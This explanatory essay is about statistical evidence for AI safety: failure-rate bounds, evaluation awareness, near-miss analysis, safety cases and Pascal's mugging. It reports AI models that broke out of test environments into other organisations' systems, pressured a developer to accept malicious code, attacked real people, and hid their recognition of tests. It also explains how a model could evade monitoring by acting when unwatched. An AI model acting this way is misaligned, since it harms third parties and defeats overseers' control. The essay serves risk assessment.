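Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of its runs, and one run has no effect on another. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean series would be a remarkable coincidence, so statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

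(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.03%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't exclude 0.03%. At that rate, a model that people run a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes three million clean runs. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of runs, so the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure, to reach one in a million.

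These numbers are manageable for ordinary mistakes, but they give little reassurance about a failure that might start an irreversible loss of control, because a rate of one in a million would still mean one such failure every day.

The public record is a much shorter series. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the world has had about four years of widely used language models without a catastrophe. If each year counts as a trial, the rule only excludes a chance of catastrophe above about 53% a year, which was already implausible without the record. For most of those years, the systems were also too weak to take control of anything. And if the danger were extinction, nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

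### Why engineers can't test their way to one in a billion

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers took over the controls of airliners. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the chance of a catastrophic software failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, a program that only just met this standard would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is more than a million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

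Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote, but this doesn't remove the need for extensive testing. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming the versions were independent enough would take about as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid. If each version fails once in 10,000 runs, and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together only once in 100 million runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the versions may fail together more often.

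Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using credences in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and sees it run for some period without failing should give only about even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. This is Laplace's rule from the forecasts of human-level AI, applied to failures instead of successes. After 10,000 clean runs, it gives a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 and a 99% chance of at least one in the next million.

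Evidence from outside the tests can improve on this. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, from a mathematical proof, that a program cannot fail in a certain way, but has no idea how often it would fail if the proof is wrong. After 10,000 clean runs, the engineer should put the chance of any failure in the next million at about one in 90,000, since most flawed programs would have failed already. A colleague is also 90% sure of the proof, but thinks a flawed program would fail only about once in a million runs. After the same tests, the colleague should put the chance at 6%.

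Tests without failures are useful evidence of safety if flaws tend to appear early, but almost no evidence if flaws stay hidden until rare conditions arise. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible amount of testing can't make anyone very confident of an extremely low failure rate unless they were already very confident before testing.

AI developers have some evidence of this kind, but no proof. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that part of Anthropic's argument is that its latest models resemble earlier ones, which it trained in similar ways and in which it found no severe, pervasive misalignment. That is a fair reason to begin with some confidence, but it is weaker if a new model can hide things its predecessors couldn't, or if the company's checks would have missed the problem in the earlier models too.

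### When tests differ from use

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the model. Suppose that 1% of real use is of a kind the testers never thought of, and that the model fails in 5% of those cases. It will then fail in 0.05% of all runs, or 500 times a day if it runs a million times a day, however many tests of other kinds it has passed.

Testers can even be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. These models, for example, ran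 without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to the versions it releases.

The runs also have to be independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends mainly on the scenario, the 10,000 runs give little more information than 100 would, so the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%. Failures can also share a cause. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built, so they are closer to one mistake found four times than to four separate warnings.

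Thousands of copies of a deployed model run at once and share the same flaws, so they can fail together. At a million runs a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean one failure each day or 365 failures on one afternoon of the year. People who could easily handle one failure a day might be unable to handle 365 in an afternoon.

### Awareness of being tested

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. More tests of the same kind would have produced more clean results. An AI system might also behave better only during tests, even if nobody programmed it to, and there is now plenty of evidence that models often identify a situation as a possible test.

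The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One result was that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

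A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. But if it behaved well whenever the possibility occurred to it, only the other 4% of runs would be evidence of how it behaves in use. Ten thousand clean runs would then count as only 400, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. Even that 4% may include runs in which the model suspected a test, because models don't always mention their suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

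Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript of an automated audit for whether this awareness had affected a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Running the same tests with and without signs of a test, and publishing the difference, would partly answer this.

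A model's belief that its situation is unreal can make its behaviour better or worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI test in which an earlier model had tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When they recreated the situation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Believing that the setting was unreal seems to have made its behaviour worse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

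Good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and a harmless model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should lower the tester's estimate to 2.3%. If a dangerous model would usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate only to 9.5%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says of Anthropic's own assessment that a model's awareness of being tested undermines the test most if the model really is dangerous, which is the case the test is meant to detect.

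Two organisations can therefore disagree about what the same improvement means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but differ over why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, which would make the models safer in use, or from greater awareness of the tests, which would not.

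### Failures that nobody noticed

How much a clean record shows also depends on whether monitoring would have detected a failure. If monitoring catches a proportion d of failures, n runs without a detected failure give an upper bound of 3/(n × d) on the failure rate. If it catches one failure in ten, 10,000 such runs support a bound of 0.3%, ten times the bound if it caught every failure.

Anthropic found three of its four incidents in July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Mowshowitz notes that the company searched only after events at OpenAI prompted it to, and asks how it can be sure it would notice something worse. The search also missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, which happened in January, was not found until August.

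Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it doesn't amount to 481 million trials, because a model with no route to the outside has no opportunity to leave. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models may also miss the same problems they do.

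### Learning from near misses

Waiting to count disasters means learning their frequency too late. Nuclear regulators avoid this by using *precursor analysis*, which estimates the chance of a disaster from events that could have led to one but didn't. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had such a programme since 1979. Its analysts enter the failures from an actual event at a power station into a model of the plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

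Suppose an event disables one of two backup pumps. If the other pump fails to start once in 100 times, and the operators' last resort fails once in 20, the event had a one in 2,000 chance of becoming a meltdown. Twenty such events in 1,000 years of reactor operation would imply about one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years. Applying the rule of three to the same 1,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would give only an upper bound of three per 1,000. The estimate from near misses is 300 times lower than that bound, but it depends on the failure rates for the pump and the operators being right.

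Near misses are useful only if people act on them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators understood the problem in time. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core.

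### The July 2026 break-in as a precursor

The same method can organise what people know about the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. Several safeguards stood between the test and a lasting loss of control:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The models keep to what their developer intends | Failed |
| The test environment keeps them in | Failed |
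| The developer stops them before they reach anyone else | Failed |
| The target detects and contains the intrusion | Worked |
| The developer can shut the system down | Worked |

It is hard to estimate how likely the last two were to fail. Engineers know how often a type of pump fails because they have started thousands of them, but nobody has records of how often organisations contain an intrusion by advanced AI. If five such incidents happen in a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in irreversible loss of control, the risk is about 0.5% a year. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, the risk is 0.005%. The first figure may be too high for July's models, which may have been unable to keep themselves running for long outside their developer's computers.

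The incident can be read as a warning of worse to come. Three safeguards failed in succession, and one of the two that worked belonged to the victim, a technology company with its own security staff. A hospital or a water company might not have noticed. The incident wasn't isolated either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. In the worst case, it tried to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities.

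On the other reading, these were contained failures of a kind that makes technology safer. People stopped the intrusion at Hugging Face, and AISI (2026) found that its own incident had caused no real-world harm, though it still called the incident serious. Organisations then made corrections. AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how it also tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October AISI could resume most of its testing. Anthropic searched for similar cases in response to events at OpenAI. In the system card released with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer reckless actions than with earlier models, which it attributes to better alignment and stronger controls.

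Both readings can be right, because they concern different parts of the calculation. Corrections reduce how often models get out, but greater ability raises the chance that a model that gets out will defeat the remaining safeguards. A correction aimed at the last incident may do nothing about that. Fewer incidents would therefore only partly support the optimistic reading. It would matter more if developers began to catch these incidents as they happened, instead of hearing about them from the victim or finding them months later in old transcripts.

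### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case combines test results, near misses and evidence about monitoring, each of which covers only part of the risk. It starts from a main claim, such as "this model's risk is low enough for use inside the company", divides it into smaller claims, and attaches an argument and evidence to each. A good safety case also lists its *defeaters*, the findings that would make a claim fail.

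Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 contains an argument of this kind. It treats the expected harm from each type of misalignment as a product: the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the ratings for misalignment that arises without anyone intending it:

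| Type of misalignment | Chance it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low expected harm (one rating for both) | | Low |

In the first row, Anthropic acknowledges that it has seen examples of misalignment in its models, but argues that the known kinds do little harm and that safeguards would catch most of it. For unknown but widespread misalignment, the argument relies much more on the problem not existing, because a problem that has escaped every check has probably escaped the safeguards too.

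Part of the case for the safeguards applies the arithmetic behind the rule of three to detection. A misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it did serious damage, many of those attempts would be visible to monitors, and staff need to catch only one. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of discovery, 20 attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one discovery. But a model that could tell when it was unmonitored might make all 20 attempts then. To prevent irreversible harm, staff would also have to discover an attempt before one succeeded.

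All of this depends on the claim that the models lack strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the checks on them without leaving signs. Finding no evidence of misalignment is good evidence of its absence only if that claim is true. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one did, so they are not independent arguments.

The case also has to cover every serious way harm could occur. Anthropic lists eight, including a model escaping with a copy of itself and a model corrupting research on AI safety. Mowshowitz objects that a plan for eight anticipated dangers is little evidence that one could handle an unanticipated one, and that the list concentrates on deliberate harm. According to Mowshowitz, much of the damage in the OpenAI incident was a side effect of what the models were trying to do. This gap is serious because the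 case is meant mainly to reassure people about surprises.

### What "low" means

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called misalignment risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating was still "low" in November for Mythos 5.2, which often considered whether it was being tested.

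Anthropic attaches no number to any of these words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10%, while a nuclear engineer might hesitate to use it for one in 1,000. Such differences can change a decision. The project described earlier is worth starting only if the chance of failure is below about 2%, so a reader who takes "low" to mean 0.01% would start it, while one who takes it to mean 5% would not.

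The change in August gives some idea of how the company uses the word. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its specific claims pointed to a very low risk for the dangers they covered, but settled on "low" because it had become less certain. This makes a rough allowance for argument error without giving a figure. Mowshowitz criticizes several of the claims but agrees that uncertainty about the whole argument is enough to justify the higher rating.

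The August rating covers only risks from models that already existed, but it includes actions that would make a later catastrophe more likely as well as immediate disasters. In February Anthropic treated an action that raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half as doing about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself. It also distinguished the risk its own models add, given that other companies' models exist, from the risk if the whole industry behaved as it does. The total risk can be large even if one company adds little to it.

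Some of the evidence behind these ratings no longer distinguishes well between models. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did not run many of its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on them. It relied more on staff's experience of using the model in daily work and on internal measures of the pace of research. It counted a sustained doubling of that pace due to AI as "dramatic acceleration", and said its indicators would be slow to reveal a very recent change. Shortly before Mythos 5.2 came out, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes that decision and complains that these judgements ultimately rest on "vibes", but tentatively accepts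 the "low" rating for misalignment.

Expert judgement is unavoidable here, but a numerical range would still be better than a word like "low". If Anthropic said that "low" meant between 0.1% and 1% for a stated harm over a stated period, readers could compare one report with the next, and outside reviewers could challenge a specific estimate. METR reviewed the pilot report in 2025. Mowshowitz points out that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

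### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case has traditionally also been evidence that the engineers understood the system, because they had to understand it to write a good one. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this no longer holds, because companies work under growing time pressure and AI can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands.

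They propose to assess the understanding directly. The people responsible would first describe the decision, why they framed it as they did, the system in its surroundings, and the justification for calling it safe. They would then show that the argument is coherent, that facts support it, and that it either fits what outsiders know or explains why it doesn't. They would also identify its *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the purpose. For example, test runs are never exactly independent, so someone relying on the rule of three should be able to say why the assumption of independence is close enough to true, or how much the answer would change if it weren't.

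The decision-maker would then write a personal statement and be tested on it. They would have to explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if conditions changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. For example, an executive who has approved a model as "low" risk might have to say, without help, which test result would have changed their decision.

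Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its safety-critical code, and on the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that looking for weak points in people's understanding led to changes in the system and in the decision. They have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers. Passing the tests also wouldn't make a safety case correct, since Lord Kelvin understood his calculation of the Earth's age and it was still wrong. But an executive who can't say what would change the rating has no good way to tell whether the latest incident should change it.

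## When a small probability may be ignored

Anthropic describes its misalignment risk as "not fully negligible", which implies that some risks are negligible. Ordinarily, a risk is negligible if its probability multiplied by the loss is too small to justify the effort or expense of a precaution. A one in a million chance of losing a bicycle is negligible in this sense, but a one in a million chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Some philosophers defend a more radical view, that a probability below a certain level should be ignored, however large the loss. Only the radical view would let someone dismiss a small chance of extinction without asking what it would take to reduce it.

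### House fires, wagers and muggings

Suppose a house worth $400,000 has a one in 4,000 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is $100 a year, so a smoke alarm that costs $20 a year and halves that loss is worth buying, even though the owner will probably never need it. This is an ordinary small risk, because the probability comes from records of past fires and the loss has a limit.

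The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three main arguments in Pascal's text. Philosophers mostly discuss the third, which holds that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists, so belief has infinite expected value at any probability above zero. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares this to a lottery ticket with an infinite prize. The ticket has infinite expected value however small the chance of winning.

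The infinite prize in Pascal's wager is also the argument's weakness. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own followers. If each promise is worth infinity, multiplying its value by its probability gives no reason to prefer one religion over another. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinity.

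These replies do not apply to Pascal's mugging, because its stakes are finite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but any probability a person could write out in digits is far too large to offset 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths.

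Yudkowsky's puzzle was about how to assign probabilities. One formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its shortest description. But a few symbols are enough to describe 3↑↑↑↑3, so the threat can grow enormously while its probability hardly falls. Yudkowsky expected a person to dismiss the stranger's threat but worried that an AI built to follow the arithmetic would not.

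*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten to bring a gun. Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days, in exchange for a wallet worth one. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

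In Pascal's mugging, the mugger names the prize after hearing the probability, so he can promise enough to outweigh whatever doubt Pascal expresses. A house fire is different because the possible loss doesn't grow as the owner's estimate of the fire's probability falls.

### Ways to refuse the mugger

Pascal could lower the probability each time the promise grows. He does this at first, when the mugger offers money. He puts the chance of getting 100 livres back at one in 1,000, and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise rose, no promise would be large enough to tempt him. But under this rule, no amount of evidence could make some claims believable. *Pascal's Muggle* describes someone so sceptical of a stranger's claim to be able to save an unimaginable number of lives that they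 would have to keep disbelieving it even after the stranger snapped their fingers and made a giant silhouette appear.

Another idea is to allow for errors in estimating tiny probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell's (2022) continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a friend points out that such estimates are probably too high on average. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵ and Pascal is equally likely to guess 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁶, his average guess is 3.7 times the true value, because a guess ten times too high raises the average more than a guess ten times too low reduces it.

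That is a good reason to distrust someone who multiplies a guess of one in a trillion by a vast benefit, but it doesn't protect Pascal. Suppose half of muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. If Pascal can't tell them apart, the real chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, he has overestimated by a factor of two and should refuse a deal that seems to offer 1.5 days for one. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, he has underestimated by a factor of 5,000 and should accept such a deal. He should therefore plan to trust the muggers who seem less honest to him. Russell concludes that allowing for error changes how large the prize must be for Pascal to accept, but that some prize is always large enough.

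### Fermi's "remote possibility"

A Pascal's mugging is suspicious because its probability is minute and supported by almost no evidence. People sometimes dismiss any argument about extinction as a Pascal's mugging because the stakes are so large, but ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a dangerous operation, can also have large stakes.

*Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with an episode from the early history of nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and his colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release the neutrons a chain reaction needed. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per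 cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Yudkowsky argues that Fermi had no physical reason to put the probability as low as ten per cent, and would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had expected Rabi's answer. He therefore rejects the reading that Fermi should have multiplied a small probability by a large harm. If people may ignore small probabilities, anyone who wants to avoid a subject has a reason to give it a low probability. For this reason, Yudkowsky rejects any rule of reasoning that would lead people to ignore a real danger to the planet if they faced one.

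This may be unfair to Fermi. Nobody had yet measured whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi on the experiments, later recalled that nothing known at the time guaranteed it. Ten per cent might have been a reasonable estimate. Rabi's reply holds either way, because a ten per cent chance was enough to justify precautions. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

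Yudkowsky refuses to multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes. He thinks a plan that depends on a one in 10,000 chance of an enormous payoff is almost certainly doomed, and he expects that anyone who looks will find a more likely way to do as much good. This is advice about choosing between projects, and it doesn't show that a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is acceptable to the people it threatens.

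### One in a million

Ordinary practice suggests that a probability must be well below one in a million before it can be ignored. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure very rarely leads to a fatal crash. Airliners nevertheless have more than one engine, pilots practise for an engine failure just after take-off, and crews discuss before each flight how they would respond to one. The chance that any one of these briefings prevents a crash is far below one in a million. Astronomers also search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is perhaps one in a million per century or less. Few people regard these precautions as examples of Pascal's mugging.

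Society may spend too much on some of these precautions, but a small probability isn't enough to show that. Someone who thinks so has to argue that the cost exceeds the expected benefit, which is what calling a risk negligible ordinarily means.

Whether a small probability may be ignored also depends on how well founded it is. An astronomer's estimate of a one-in-a-trillion chance of an asteroid strike may be reliable enough to use directly in a calculation, while the same estimate of the chance that a stranger has magic powers could be wrong by a factor of a billion. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this sometimes justifies treating their probability as zero.

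If the evidence on AI can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 10% risk, it doesn't justify rounding the risk down to zero. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. Even if that were 1,000 times too high, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, which is still above the level at which airlines take precautions. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion could reasonably call the topic Pascalian, if their argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

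### The case for counting every chance

Many philosophers would still like a rule that lets them refuse the mugger but keep the smoke alarm, and such a rule is surprisingly hard to write. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems an excellent trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

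The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever the prize and the chance of winning it, some much larger prize makes up for a slightly lower chance.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. Therefore, any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.

Beckstead and Thomas call the conclusion *recklessness*, and other philosophers call nearly the same view *fanaticism*. Anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises. Few want to give up the second premise, so the dispute is mainly about the first, whose denial Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a similar argument about harms, in which, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

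*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts the conclusion. Its main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Nearly everyone's intuition is to prevent the death, but Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In experiments, people have refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and jurors have been as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million.

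Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse. If there is a ceiling on how much good is possible, the value of saving someone today depends on how close the world is to that ceiling. A donor might then have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to buy a malaria net. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection, arguing that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies.

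They give another argument against timidity, which starts with a machine that has a 10% chance of operating and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An upgrade makes it save 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases in which it operates and 999 in the other 1%, which looks like a clear improvement. Each further upgrade multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one life from the smaller. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory might rank this final machine no higher than the original, in which case at least one of the upgrades was not an improvement, though it is hard to say which.

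Fanaticism has serious problems too. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Since every prize is finite, a player who maximizes expected value should be willing to give up whatever they win for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas prove that all reckless theories lead to gambles like this, unless they violate an even more basic principle about comparing options. They also show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

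Fanaticism, the view that high enough stakes can justify a choice however small the probability, would give little guidance about AI. People who fear extinction can cite a tiny chance of losing an immense future, and people who want to build superintelligence quickly can cite a tiny chance of gaining one, so the decision would depend on which side imagined the higher stakes.

### The case for a cut-off, and its costs

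Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea dates back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton's practical argument is that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes take gambles that almost certainly leave them poor and close to death, and that nobody lives long enough for the rare wins to make up for this.

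Wilkinson replies that the second point is stronger for a person's own welfare than for the good of the world, because many people make many separate gambles and even long shots eventually succeed. That reply works for charities that fund a thousand unrelated projects. It is much weaker for extinction, since everyone is then gambling on the same event and a single loss prevents any further gambles.

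A simple cut-off has a technical problem, because even a likely outcome can be divided into versions that each fall below it. Suppose someone is offered a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable cut-off, so a person who ignored every one of them would see no value in the offer. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in 1,000, an analyst could likewise describe 10,000 equally likely versions of it, each with a probability of one in ten million, and dismiss them all.

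To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the two extremes, up to a fixed total probability. The 10,000 versions then count together. But this makes decisions depend far too much on where the cut-off is set. With a cut-off of one in a million, someone would prefer a 0.99 in a million chance of human extinction to a 1.01 in a million chance of a broken finger, because only the chance of extinction is small enough to ignore entirely. The rule also still permits gambles on small chances. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good, which hardly seems less reckless than acting on a smaller chance.

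No available theory avoids all of these results. For decisions about AI, it is more useful to ask where a cut-off could be defended. The options are limited because a risk can be split into parts, each small enough to fall below the cut-off.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Suppose a company's plan to build superintelligence carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The plan consists of 1,000 decisions, such as whether to start a training run or give a model access to another system, and each adds an equal share of the risk, about one in ten million. If the company may ignore any risk below one in a million, it can make all 1,000 decisions without ever considering the risk of catastrophe, even though the risk of the whole plan is 100 times the cut-off.

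Calculating expected losses avoids this problem. With eight billion people alive, each decision carries 800 expected deaths, so 1,000 decisions carry 800,000. The plan as a whole carries the same number, however anyone divides it.

The problem affects individuals too. Suppose that crossing a road without looking adds a one-in-two-million chance of serious injury. Someone who does this once a day for 70 years has about a 1.3% chance of serious injury from the habit, so they should consider the risk of the whole habit rather than of each crossing.

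Defenders of a cut-off can say the same about the company and apply the cut-off to the plan. They then need a rule for which decisions to count together. Nearly every activity exceeds one in a million if the total includes enough decisions by enough people, and none does if it includes too few. A sensible rule is to add up the risks that one body can control, so a company's board should consider all 1,000 decisions and a regulator should consider every company. But the company might want to count only one model, and a government only one year.

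A much lower cut-off would be harder to abuse. To hide a one in 10,000 risk below a cut-off of one in a quadrillion, someone would have to split it into more than 100 billion parts. But a cut-off that low would exclude little besides cases like Pascal's mugging, and it would not exclude the probabilities people usually give for AI catastrophe. A cut-off high enough to exclude those probabilities would be easy to abuse by splitting up risks.

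### Small chances of making a difference

The value of working to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much the work changes the probability of a good outcome. A plan that works 90% of the time achieves nothing if someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Any one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is usually tiny, even if the catastrophe is likely, so working on it can seem Pascalian. But if a plan has a 5% chance of working, and would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% if it did, it reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points on average.

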